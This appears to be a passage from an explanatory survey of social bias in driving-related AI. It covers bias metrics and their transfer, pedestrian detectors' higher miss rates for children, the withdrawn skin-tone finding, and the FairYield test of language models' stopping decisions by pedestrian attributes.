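The researchers found no relationship that held across tasks and languages. For coreference, the two measures had a moderate positive correlation when the embeddings came from word2vec and no significant correlation when they came from fastText. For English hate speech there was no overall relationship, and for one measure the direction depended on how the researchers had changed the embeddings. Before any changes, detectors using fastText were 10 percentage points more precise for hate speech against men than against women, while those using word2vec were 4 points less precise.

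Later work suggests that the mismatch between the tests was partly responsible. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words from the application tests. The correlations were moderate to high for coreference but still close to zero for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) describes the reverse experiment. An embedding measure correlated strongly with bias in an application when both used the same dataset, but explained only 2.5% of the variation when the embedding measure used a different one.

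An embedding score can therefore be useful if the words and sentences used to compute it closely match the application, but that is hard to check without also testing the application. A developer who wants to know whether a driving model treats children differently would do better to test it on street scenes with children than to compare its embeddings of names and pleasant words.

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) used the same measure of bias before and after adapting newer language models, including two versions of Llama 3. They adapted the models only by changing the prompt. The task was to identify which of two people, such as a nurse and a farmer, a pronoun referred to. For each occupation, the researchers calculated how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. Across 40 occupations, these differences before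 and after prompting had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model.

This doesn't contradict the fine-tuning experiments, because prompting leaves the weights unchanged. The correlation can also be high even if the bias shrinks. In the larger Llama 3, the average difference fell from 22% to 10% with a simple instruction, but the most biased occupations tended to stay the same. Sivakumar and colleagues don't claim that the original bias caused the later one.

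Their results for ambiguous sentences are probably more relevant to driving. The smaller Llama 3 relied on stereotypes much more when the pronoun could grammatically refer to either person. Its average difference after seeing a few worked examples was 46% for these sentences, compared with less than 6% when only one answer was possible.

None of these tests used GPT-2, so they don't measure how much of its bias a captioning system would inherit. GPT-2's probabilities for "he" and "she" seem more likely to be relevant than its association scores, because a captioning system uses those probabilities to choose words.

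### What 131 versions of CLIP have in common

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict the doubts about association tests. The researchers ran 26 association tests, which compared words, images or both, on each of 131 versions of CLIP, the type of image and text network used in ClipCap and OLIVE. Between them, the versions used 26 training datasets, and they ranged from about 100 million to 5 billion parameters.

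The training dataset predicted the bias scores best. Architecture, model size and dataset size had no significant effect. Networks trained on data that another neural network had filtered for quality had the highest scores. Their average effect size was about 0.6 higher than that of networks trained on CC12M. The creators of CC12M had replaced names with a generic word for a person, which may have removed some social associations. Ghate and colleagues regard this explanation as a hypothesis because they compared existing models whose datasets differed in many ways.

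"Downstream performance" in the title refers to accuracy on 35 image tasks, such as naming objects, measured without further training, not to how fairly an application treats people. A correlation with that accuracy is therefore not evidence that bias passes to a downstream model.

Most of the strong correlations also don't involve social groups. More accurate networks more strongly associated flowers with pleasantness and insects with unpleasantness. The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.69, depending on whether the test used words or images. For instruments and weapons, the range was 0.71 to 0.82. Better networks may simply be better at learning associations that most people share.

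Results for social groups were mixed. A preference for European American over African American faces correlated with accuracy (0.35) in the image-only test, while most other tests of race and age found no significant relationship. In two gender tests the correlation was negative, at −0.51 and −0.27. The expected stereotype in these tests was a stronger association of women with pleasantness, so more accurate networks tended to associate pleasantness more with men.

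Ghate and colleagues give developers a good reason to examine the training data of any version of CLIP they use. Their work is compatible with that of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues and Steed and colleagues, who measured unequal treatment by finished applications. A developer who chose the CLIP version with the lowest association scores would still have to test the driving model for bias.

### When predictions are more skewed than the data

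A downstream model can also add bias of its own. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, call this bias amplification. They studied imSitu, a set of pictures in which annotators recorded what was happening and who was doing it. For an activity such as cooking, the bias towards women is

b = (cooking pictures labelled "woman") / (cooking pictures labelled "woman" or "man")

Women were 66% of the people cooking in the training data. A model trained on that data labelled 84% of the people cooking in new pictures as women. If the new pictures had the same mix as the training data, as the researchers assumed, the model amplified the bias by 18 percentage points.

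A model can produce this result just by maximizing its accuracy. Suppose there are 100 new pictures of people cooking, 66 of women and 34 of men. In 47 of them, the person's sex is clear, and the model correctly labels 31 women and 16 men. The other 53 show someone from behind or in poor light, and the only useful clue is that the person is cooking.

If two-thirds of the people cooking are women, the best guess for each unclear picture is "woman". The model makes that guess all 53 times and is right about 35 times. The other 18 people are men mislabelled as women. This brings the total labelled as women to 31 + 53 = 84, which happens to match the result for imSitu.

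The model could preserve the original proportions by guessing "woman" for about 35 of the 53 unclear pictures, chosen at random, and "man" for the other 18. On average, it would then get only about 29 right, since 53 × (0.66² + 0.34²) ≈ 29. Training for accuracy therefore favours the skewed answer. If all 100 pictures were clear, the model would not have to guess, and the amplification would disappear.

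Cooking was an unusually strong case. Across 212 activities in imSitu, the average amplification was 5 percentage points, and just under half of the activities showed any amplification. The average was 7.2 points for activities in which at least 70% of the people were of one sex. Driving was among the activities with a heavy bias towards men. On COCO, where the task was to name objects, the average amplification was 3.6 points.

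Zhao and colleagues reduced the amplification by 40% to 48% with almost no loss of accuracy. Their method adjusts the predictions for the whole test set together so that the proportions stay close to those in the training data. A car could not easily do this, because it has to interpret each scene as it arrives. Correct proportions would also not protect a pedestrian whom the model had described wrongly.

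High average accuracy can hide these mistakes, just as it can hide a detector's failure to find wheelchair users. In *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) trained a network to classify birds that usually appeared against a typical background. For part of the training, its accuracy on birds with unusual backgrounds rose while its average accuracy fell. A developer who kept the version with the best average would have rejected the improvement. The researchers' method records which training images the network has difficulty classifying and shows it the rarer kind more often, so it doesn't need labels for each group.

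### Bias in the rest of the caption

Bias in captions can affect more than the word for a person. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, developed LIC, a measure that covers the whole sentence. They hide words such as "woman" and "he", then train a classifier to guess the person's gender from what remains. For example, if a caption about a woman mentions a kitchen and one about a man in a similar picture doesn't, the classifier can use that difference.

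The score for a set of captions is the classifier's average confidence, counting wrong guesses as zero. Suppose it guesses correctly for three captions with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and wrongly for a fourth. The score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0) / 4 = 0.575. The researchers calculate this for captions generated by a model and for captions written by people:

LIC = score for generated captions − score for human captions

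If the human captions scored 0.5, LIC would be 0.075. A positive value means the model has amplified the bias. People use a larger vocabulary than captioning models, which could distort the comparison, so the researchers replace any word in the human captions that the model never uses with a placeholder.

Hirota and colleagues tested nine captioning models on COCO images. One of them included the Equalizer, an addition other researchers designed to make a model choose "man" or "woman" based on the person instead of the surroundings. By the new measure, the Equalizer amplified gender bias in the caption as a whole. A developer who checked only whether the gender word was correct would have missed this.

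None of the nine models used GPT-2 to write its captions, so the result doesn't directly apply to ClipCap or to the GPT-2 system that describes driving videos. Anyone with labelled images and the captions these two systems generate could calculate LIC for them. For driving, hiding the words "child" and "adult" would be more useful than hiding gender words, because differences in how the rest of the caption describes children and adults could affect what a planner predicts the person will do.

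### Which conditions hold in driving

These experiments suggest that a bias is more likely to survive if a developer freezes most of the pretrained network, if the fine-tuning dataset is small or has few examples that could correct the bias, or if the input is ambiguous.

Among driving systems, OLIVE keeps its image network frozen, while Waymo fine-tuned its vision-language model on driving data. Fine-tuning can change some or all of a model's layers, so outsiders can't judge the risk unless the developer publishes how many changed.

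Driving datasets are large, but they contain little data on some groups. In the European audit, only about 1% of people were children, and the sample from KITTI had no wheelchair users. Fine-tuning on data without wheelchair users would give a detector no examples to correct what it had learned about wheelchairs from web images. The 512 to 4,096 images that Wang and Russakovsky needed are not a reliable guide to how many examples would be enough, because the faces in those images were much clearer and more uniform than people in a street. A company with its own fleet could collect far more data than the public datasets contain.

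Ambiguous images are unavoidable on the road. If nearly all pedestrians in the training data are adults, guessing "adult" for a small figure at dusk will be right most often, even though some of those figures are children. Models may also rely on expectations when the image is clear. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) found this in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, where they showed leading models of the time altered pictures of familiar things, such as a chicken with three legs.

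A detector often has to distinguish a person from the background. Most of a street image is background, so a network that minimises total errors may classify an unclear figure as background. But a detector also outputs a confidence score, so its developer can program the car to slow down when there is a 20% chance of a child in the road, even though "no child" is more likely to be correct. How much bias is amplified therefore depends partly on how the developer weighs false alarms against missed people.

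Apart from the stop-sign attack, these experiments used faces, household objects, animals and text. None of them tested whether ImageNet's shortage of pictures from India would make a fine-tuned pedestrian detector less accurate there, or whether GPT-2's gender associations would change how a captioning model describes a driver, so both claims are extrapolations. A more direct test would be to fine-tune two copies of the same detector on the same street images, one pretrained on ImageNet and the other on a more varied collection, and compare how many children and wheelchair users each misses.

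## Pedestrian detectors tested on street images

Researchers have compared how often detectors miss different groups of pedestrians, using several datasets from the European audit with labels added for age, sex or skin tone. The widely reported finding about skin tone has mostly not held up, but the finding about children has.

### What counts as a miss

A detector outputs boxes, each with a confidence score from 0 to 1, and the researcher discards those that score below a chosen threshold. A remaining box is a hit if it overlaps an annotator's box closely enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, or IoU:

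IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them

Suppose an annotator's box is 50 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 40 × 100 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. Tests of pedestrian detectors usually count a box as a hit if its IoU is above 0.5, so this box is a hit. It is a miss in tests that require 0.75, although the detector has plainly found the person.

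The miss rate is the share of labelled people without a hit:

miss rate = people missed / (people found + people missed)

The gap between two groups is the difference between their miss rates. If a detector misses 30 of 100 children and 100 of 1,000 adults, the miss rates are 30% and 10%, and the gap is 20 percentage points. Researchers can't compare false alarms between groups in the same way, because a false alarm, such as a box around a signpost, contains no person to assign to a group.

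### Skin tone and the fit of the box

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, tested detectors on BDD100K, a large set of American driving images. They asked crowd workers to sort pedestrians into lighter and darker skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to predict how easily skin burns. In a trial, even a single annotator classified the same person differently on different occasions, mostly because the pictures were tiny. The researchers therefore kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels and whose labels at least two of three workers agreed on. That left 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people in the training images. The researchers labelled the validation images themselves (387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people) and used these for their main tests.

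Wilson and colleagues ran eight versions of two common detectors, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, all trained on COCO. With a required IoU of 0.5, average precision was practically the same for lighter-skinned people (92.0%) and darker-skinned people (91.4%). With a required IoU of 0.75, it was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. The team emphasises the stricter test because BDD100K's competition uses it.

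The detectors seem to have found both groups about equally well but drawn less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. This could matter because a planner might use the edges of a box to estimate how far away someone is, or whether they have stepped into the lane. But it is a much smaller problem than failing to detect the person.

Part of the gap may also come from the annotations. Wilson and colleagues mention that BDD100K's boxes often include things a person is carrying, such as an umbrella or a suitcase, while COCO's generally don't. A detector trained on COCO could therefore fail the strict test for anyone with a large bag, which would contribute to the gap only if darker-skinned people in the images carried more. One version of Faster R-CNN had a gap of 9.5 points after training on COCO and 6.3 after training on BDD100K, which fits this explanation, though it would account for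 only part of the gap.

Neither partly hidden people nor time of day explained the gap. When the researchers removed partly hidden people, the gap at the 0.75 IoU requirement grew slightly, to 12.5 points. When they used only daytime images, a gap of 5.5 points remained for the detector trained on BDD100K. At night that detector did better on darker-skinned people, but the night images included only 15 of them. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly cites this work as finding 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. The 2.8 points are the gap across all the images, averaged over many IoU requirements.

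Wilson and colleagues also tried making the detector's mistakes on darker-skinned people count three times as much in training. Its strict score rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people. Both groups gained, so the gap shrank only from 6.3 to 5.1 points.

These results are uncertain because the sample included only 100 darker-skinned people. The researchers estimate that a detector's score for that group could be wrong by 17 points, and that confirming a true gap of 5 points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. They point out that the gap appeared in several detectors, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. All eight detectors processed the same 487 people, so a few awkward boxes could have lowered all eight scores.

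### Children and adults

In *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test of eight detectors on 8,311 images. The images came from four datasets: CityPersons, BDD100K, and the daytime and night-time parts of EuroCity Persons, which they count separately. Two annotators recorded age for 20,115 people and sex for 16,070, and a third person settled their disagreements. Skin tone was available only for BDD100K, where the 3,513 labels match Wilson and colleagues' training set exactly.

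The annotators labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely hidden. This made their work easier, and their agreement on age, corrected for chance, was at least 0.83 in every dataset, about twice the figure in the European audit. The test therefore leaves out a situation that drivers fear, a child half hidden by a parked car.

The first four detectors in the table detect many kinds of object, and the other four were built for pedestrians. The middle columns give overall miss rates, and the last two give the gap between children and adults in percentage points.

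| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap by day | Gap at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.64% | 42.47% | 29.97 | 37.12 |
| RetinaNet | 14.36% | 44.33% | 29.19 | 43.01 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.24% | 26.06% | 20.50 | 26.46 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.12% | 26.57% | 21.05 | 26.99 |
| ALFNet | 36.62% | 53.47% | 22.90 | 18.00 |
| CSP | 37.74% | 50.42% | 18.28 | 12.64 |
| MGAN | 33.58% | 46.53% | 15.59 | 19.30 |
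| PRNet | 44.69% | 61.25% | 22.13 | 20.36 |
| Average | 23.75% | 43.89% | 22.45 | 25.48 |

On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, a gap of 20.14 points. Every detector missed more children than adults in every dataset, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations. With 591 children in the sample, the average gap could be off by about 4 points, much less than the gap itself.

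The average hides large differences between detectors. Cascade R-CNN, the best detector for adults, missed children at about five times the rate it missed adults. For PRNet, the worst, the ratio was only 1.4. A developer who picks the detector with the lowest miss rate gets roughly the safest one for both groups, but children make up a larger share of the people it still misses.

The specialised pedestrian detectors did surprisingly badly. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used three of the same designs, which they say were trained on CityPersons, a dataset of only dry daytime scenes, mostly from Germany. If Li and colleagues' copies were also trained on it, distribution shift is the likely reason for their poor results. Even among the large, nearby, lighter-skinned people in BDD100K, ALFNet missed 42.55%, compared with 5.91% for Faster R-CNN. In these tests, miss rates differed more between detectors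 than between any groups of people.

### The skin-tone gap that disappeared

Most people heard about the first version of this work, which Li and colleagues posted on 5 August 2023. It reported that detectors were 7.52 points better at finding light-skinned people than dark-skinned people. The university, King's College London, put this finding in the headline of its announcement, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), and Gizmodo did the same in *Driverless Cars Are Worse at Spotting Kids and Dark-Skinned People, Study Says*. The OECD's *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023) added the finding to an international register of AI incidents and called the disparities a credible risk of harm.

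In the revised version, the detectors missed 30.15% of light-skinned people and 29.71% of dark-skinned people, a gap of 0.44 points in the opposite direction. By April 2024 the work had a third version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), whose summary highlights age.

Two of the eight detectors account for nearly all of the change. The table gives dry-weather miss rates, which both analyses include for every detector.

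| Detector | Earlier: light skin | Earlier: dark skin | Revised: light skin | Revised: dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.50% | 33.68% | 4.19% | 3.47% |
| RetinaNet | 8.77% | 33.16% | 6.56% | 3.81% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.74% | 2.95% | 4.59% | 2.60% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.04% | 2.78% | 3.93% | 2.60% |
| ALFNet | 34.66% | 36.98% | 34.90% | 36.92% |
| CSP | 52.90% | 57.12% | 53.05% | 57.02% |
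| MGAN | 44.48% | 47.92% | 44.68% | 47.83% |
| PRNet | 51.59% | 52.95% | 51.99% | 52.86% |

In the earlier analysis, YOLOX and RetinaNet missed a third of dark-skinned people. The average gap was 7.36 points, but it would have been about 1.2 points without these two detectors. In the revised analysis, the same two detectors missed fewer than 4% of dark-skinned people, and the results for the other six hardly changed.

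These figures don't explain why the results changed. Both YOLOX and RetinaNet also missed far fewer adults in the revised results, so Li and colleagues may have switched to stronger versions of them. But a stronger model should help both groups to a similar degree, and YOLOX's misses fell by about a third for light-skinned people and by nine-tenths for dark-skinned people, so an error in the first set of runs seems more likely.

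The revised result is also more consistent with other evidence. Wilson and colleagues found almost no difference at an IoU of 0.5, the threshold Li and colleagues also used. Xiang and colleagues found no significant difference between skin tones for Faster R-CNN when most of a person's body was visible, and the people with skin-tone labels in BDD100K are those who appear large and clear in the images.

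The average of 0.44 combines larger differences in opposite directions. All four general detectors missed light-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.9 points, while three of the four pedestrian detectors missed dark-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points. The revision also changed the conclusions about contrast. In the earlier version, all the detectors had more trouble with dark-skinned people as image contrast fell. In the revised version, some detectors, such as CSP and PRNet, still did, but RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN had more trouble with light-skinned people.

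### How many people the night results include

At night the average miss rate rose for every group, and all three gaps widened. The gap between women and men grew from 0.09 points to 3.37, and the gap between children and adults from 22.45 to 25.48. The skin-tone gap grew from 0.15 to 3.16, with light-skinned people missed more often. Li and colleagues conclude that low light makes detectors more biased against women and children.

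The night results don't include the number of people in each group, but it can be calculated from the miss rates, because each rate is a whole number of misses divided by the number of people. At night, Cascade R-CNN missed 33.80% of children and YOLOX missed 54.93%, which are 24/71 and 39/71. The night rates for all eight detectors are consistent with 71 children. The daytime rates are all consistent with 520, and the two groups add up to 591, the total that Li and colleagues report. The same method gives 119 dark-skinned and 411 light-skinned people at night, 1,583 women, 1,702 men and about 5,100 adults.

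With these numbers, one can calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true gap in 95% of such samples. The margin on either side of a measured gap is

margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people. For children and adults at night:

margin = 1.96 × √( 0.632 × 0.368/71 + 0.377 × 0.623/5,100 ) ≈ 0.113

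The gap is therefore 25.5 points, give or take 11.3.

| Comparison at night | Miss rates | People | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | 63.20%, 37.72% | 71, about 5,100 | 25.5 | 14.2 to 36.8 |
| Women and men | 36.57%, 33.20% | 1,583, 1,702 | 3.4 | 0.1 to 6.6 |
| Light and dark skin | 47.17%, 44.01% | 411, 119 | 3.2 | −7.0 to 13.3 |

The interval for the gap against children is well above zero. The interval for the gap against women barely excludes zero, and the one for the gap against light-skinned people includes it. These intervals are rough. They are probably a little too wide because each figure averages eight detectors, but they may be too narrow because the formula treats each person as independent, and people in the same dark image are likely to be missed together.

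Li and colleagues' data don't show whether the bias against children is worse at night. The gap grew by 3 points from day to night, but the margin of error on that change is about 12 points, so the gap could be considerably larger at night, or smaller. Only 20 children appeared in the rain images, so the finding that rain barely affects the gap is unreliable.

The evidence that detectors miss more women than men at night is stronger than the interval suggests. When Li and colleagues tested the eight detectors individually, six had a significant gap at night. The mix of datasets could distort this result, because 26% of the men at night came from BDD100K, compared with 17% of the women, and BDD100K and EuroCity Persons aren't equally difficult. But every detector also missed more women than men in the EuroCity Persons night images alone, so the mix can't fully explain the gap.

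*InsightBoard* (Chen and Grant, 2026) reports a much larger difference for a YOLOX model on BDD100K. The model scored 94.8% for men by day and 59.3% for women at night, but these groups differ in both sex and lighting, so the comparison can't show how much either one matters. The labels are also puzzling, because Chen and Grant list 3,051 "young" people in the dataset, where Li and colleagues found 190 children.

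### How darkness can widen a gap

The gap in miss rates between children and adults can grow at night even if darkness affects everyone equally. A detector gives each possible person a score and misses anyone who scores below a threshold. Children tend to score lower than adults, so by day a larger share of them are just above the threshold. When darkness lowers every score by the same amount, a larger share of children fall below it.

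Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. By day, the average adult's score is 2 units above the threshold and the average child's is 1 unit above.

| Fall in every score | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (day) | 2.3% | 15.9% | 13.6 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 34.1 |
| 3 | 84.1% | 97.7% | 13.6 |

The gap more than doubles and then shrinks again, because in very poor conditions the detector misses nearly everyone.

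Li and colleagues' results look very similar. At night, the four general detectors missed fewer than a fifth of adults, but the average gap by which their miss rate for children exceeded that for adults grew from 25 to 33 points. The four pedestrian detectors missed between half and three-quarters of adults, and this gap shrank from 20 to 18 points.

The bell curve also lets us check the explanation on individual detectors. YOLOX missed 10.8% of adults by day and 17.8% at night, which corresponds to a fall of about 0.31 standard deviations in adults' scores. If children's scores had fallen by the same amount, YOLOX would have missed 53% of them at night. It actually missed 55%. Cascade R-CNN missed 34% of children, and the prediction was 33%. RetinaNet missed 62% rather than the predicted 52%, but with only 71 children the difference could be chance.

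The same calculation doesn't predict the result for women. YOLOX missed 9.7% of men by day and 10.0% at night, so darkness barely affected its detection of men. If darkness had affected its detection of women equally, it would have missed about 9.6% of them at night, but it missed 14.5%. The threshold can't explain this difference, so something about the women in these night images, or about where they were, made them harder to detect.

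Khoshkdahan and colleagues show this more cleanly because they changed only the threshold. Raising it has the same effect as lowering everyone's score. They compared people standing with their legs together and people with their legs apart or bent. At thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, YOLOv12-X missed 6%, 19%, 27% and 51% of people overall, and the gap in miss rates between the two poses was 4.6, 12.1, 14.8 and 15.7 points. For the smaller YOLOv12-S, the gap rose from 11.4 points at 0.25 to 13.8 at 0.5, then fell to 12.6 at 0.75, where it missed 62% of people overall.

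Part of any gap depends on the threshold that the developer chooses, but setting it too low is also dangerous because it can make the car brake for shadows. Li and colleagues suggest brightening dark images before detection. This might raise the scores, but editing cannot recover detail that the camera never captured.

### Size, pose and clothing

None of this explains why children score lower. Size is the obvious candidate. Li and colleagues found that children's bounding boxes were smaller than adults', and that the boxes of people the detectors missed were smaller than those of people they detected. They didn't compare children with adults whose boxes were the same height, which would have shown whether anything besides size was involved.

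A detector that misses a child is equally dangerous whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If children are harder to detect only because they are small, a sharper camera would help more than additional pictures of children. If they are also harder to detect because the training data contains so few of them, more pictures should help.

Pose and occlusion have large effects of their own. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors on 194,909 people from EuroCity Persons, all more than 60 pixels tall. Annotators had marked each person's joints as visible or hidden, and the researchers calculated pose from the joints' positions. The table gives the average increase in the miss rate at a threshold of 0.25.

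| Condition | Compared with | Increase in miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ankle, knee or hip hidden | same joint visible | 21.1 points |
| Wrist, elbow or shoulder hidden | same joint visible | 12.2 points |
| Eye, ear or nose hidden | same part visible | 4.7 points |
| Legs together | legs apart or bent | 6.8 points |
| Arms fairly straight | an elbow bent | 4.9 points |
| Seen from the side | seen from behind | 6.3 points |
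| Seen from the side | seen from the front | 3.0 points |

The result for side views is worrying because people crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it. The detectors missed people with fairly straight arms more often than people with a bent elbow, even though three-quarters of the people had fairly straight arms. The most common group in a dataset is therefore not always the easiest to detect.

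To check whether size explained these differences, Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis using only people taller than 110 pixels. Every difference kept its direction, and most changed by about a point or less. So pose affects detection even for people who are large in the image.

These tests didn't record age, sex or skin tone, so their figures can't be subtracted from Li and colleagues' gaps. Behind a car bonnet 0.9 metres high, an adult of 1.75 metres is visible from the waist up, but only the top 20 centimetres of a 1.1-metre child are visible. Since hidden legs and hips reduced detection most in these tests, and Li and colleagues left out people who were more than slightly hidden, the detection gap between adults and children on a real street could well be larger than 20 points.

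Clothing could be part of the reason that detectors missed more women at night, but neither Li and colleagues nor Khoshkdahan and colleagues recorded what people were wearing. A long coat or skirt hides the shape of the legs, which might have the same effect as standing with them together, and dark clothes blend into a dark background. Li and colleagues found that the gap against women grew as contrast fell, but they measured the contrast of the whole image, not of a person against the background.

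Fine-tuning can reduce one of these differences and increase another. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv12-S on CityPersons, the gap between people with their legs together and the rest fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points at a threshold of 0.75. But the gap between people seen from the side and those seen from behind rose from 3.7 to 7.9 points at a threshold of 0.25.

### From research detectors to cars

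Li and colleagues tested detectors that anyone can download, not the software in a particular car. Manufacturers keep their software secret, but in Government Technology's *Are driverless cars less effective at spotting kids and people of color?*, Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, argues that they usually build on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" that their software has the same biases.

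The eight open-source detectors in one study missed between 5% and 45% of adults, and they differed in which skin tone they missed more often. Little can be inferred about a company's finished product from knowing that it started from one of them, since the product has been trained on far more data. The gap between children and adults is more likely to generalise, because all eight detectors missed children more often and the likely main cause, children's small size, affects any camera.

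In response to the 2023 reports, Waymo said that its cars also use lidar and radar to detect pedestrians, according to Biometric Update's *Autonomous cars may have a person detection bias problem with complexions*. This is a fair objection to applying the night results to such cars, because lidar supplies its own light, so darkness and skin tone should matter much less to it. But a child still reflects fewer laser pulses than an adult at the same distance, and a parked van blocks both lidar and cameras.

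A second sensor can also reduce the difference between two groups' miss rates while increasing the ratio between them. Suppose a camera misses 30% of children and 10% of adults, and a lidar misses 10% of children and 2% of adults. If the two fail independently, 3% of children and 0.2% of adults are missed by both. The difference has dropped from 20 percentage points to 2.8, and everyone is much safer, but a child is now 15 times as likely to be missed as an adult, compared with three times for the camera alone. In practice the sensors won't fail independently, because a small or half-hidden child is difficult for both to detect. Measuring how often both miss the same person requires testing the whole car.

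## Language models tested on driving decisions

A car can detect a pedestrian and still fail to stop. If a language model helps decide whether to stop, the decision could depend on who the pedestrian seems to be. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, tested for this with a benchmark called FairYield. They suspected such a bias partly because American drivers in earlier studies had yielded less often to Black pedestrians.

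### One scene, many pedestrians

The researchers collected 23,812 street images, each with one labelled pedestrian, from nuImages and from JAAD and PIE, two video collections that focus on how pedestrians and cars interact. For a text-only test, they chose 3,346 images in which the person was close to the car and began to cross in the next frame. A vision-language model, Qwen-3-VL, described each scene in up to five sentences. The researchers deleted any mention of gender and dropped scenes whose description implied that the driver had to stop, which left 3,157 scenes.

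Four language models were given each description and had to decide whether the car should stop. They were then given the same description with one added fact about the pedestrian, such as sex, religion, age or a disability. Because the rest of the description stays the same, any systematic change in the decisions must come from the added words.

| Model | Median stop rate | Differences between pedestrians |
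|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | about 70% | 92% with no gender given, 61% for women, 10% for paralysed people |
| Llama 3.1 | almost 100% | 95% for paralysed people, at least 99.6% for every other disability description |
| Mistral | almost 100% | 98% for women, 97% for men, lower with no gender given |
| GPT-4o | almost 100% | about half a point between some religions |

Qwen-3 stopped roughly 2,900 times when the pedestrian's gender was unstated, and about 980 fewer times when the pedestrian was described as female. Part of that drop comes from mentioning gender at all, because the model also stopped less often for men than for pedestrians of unstated gender. But it stopped significantly less often for women than for men, and even less often for some combinations of gender with disability, ethnicity or age.

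The result for paralysed people has another possible explanation. The scenes describe someone who is about to cross, often on foot, and a model given the information that this person is paralysed might predict that they won't. The result would then reflect a misreading of the scene rather than a lower value placed on the person. This can't fully explain the results, because Qwen-3 also had some of its lowest rates for people described as nonspeaking or as having ADHD, and neither prevents walking. Whatever the explanation, a car that assumed disabled people weren't going to cross would be dangerous.

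### What a yes or no conceals

FairYield records only whether "yes" or "no" was more probable, so its stop rates can exaggerate a small bias or hide a large one. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.52 to 0.48, the recorded decision changes from stopping to not stopping. If it falls from 0.98 to 0.60, the decision stays the same, although the model has become much less certain.

The bell curve used earlier for detection scores works here too. Let a model's leaning towards "yes" have a standard deviation of 1 across scenes, and let the car stop whenever the leaning is above zero. A stop rate of 92% means an average leaning of 1.41, and a rate of 61% means an average of 0.28. The added word has shifted the average by 1.13. Now apply the same shift to a model that starts with an average of 3:

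| Average leaning before | Stop rate before | Average leaning after | Stop rate after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 92% | 0.28 | 61% | 31 points |
| 3.00 | 99.9% | 1.87 | 96.9% | 3 points |

On this assumption, Llama 3.1's drop from at least 99.6% to 95% for paralysed people is a shift of at least 1.0, nearly as large as the one behind Qwen-3's gender gap. The high stop rates of Llama 3.1, Mistral and GPT-4o are good for the pedestrians in these scenes, but they aren't strong evidence that the models are less biased. Using scenes where stopping is less obviously right would test that better, as would comparing the probabilities themselves, which the researchers had to calculate anyway.

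Models also differ in how readily they answer "yes". In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six open vision-language models yes-or-no driving questions about images of bad weather and junctions. On the weather questions, Moondream was right 76.0% of the time when the answer was "yes" and 46.5% when it was "no". SmolVLM showed the opposite pattern, at 43.8% and 85.8%. FairYield could check for this tendency by reversing the question and asking whether the car should keep going, but the models did little better than chance on negated questions, so a reversed question might create errors of its own.

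The text test has about 584,000 prompts, but this is less reassuring than it looks because they all come from the same 3,157 scenes, some of which are probably neighbouring frames of the same video. This hardly matters for Qwen-3, whose gaps are very large, but it matters for GPT-4o, which stopped slightly less often for Muslim, Christian and Sikh pedestrians than for Jewish ones. A gap of half a percentage point is about 16 scenes. Chance would be a very poor explanation if the answer changed in only 16 scenes, always in the same direction, but it would easily explain a change in 100 scenes one way and 84 the other. The chi-square tests that Yoldas and colleagues used can't distinguish these cases, because they treat the two sets of answers as separate samples.

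Apart from GPT-4o, the models in FairYield had between 7 and 13 billion parameters, partly because larger ones are hard to run inside a car. A larger model did better in *Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters chose the best action in a road scene 54.7% of the time, compared with 40.9% for one with 7 billion. The study also tested models on 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes. Almost every model got both scenes in a pair right less often than its accuracy on single scenes would predict, which suggests that the answers depended on features the two pictures shared.

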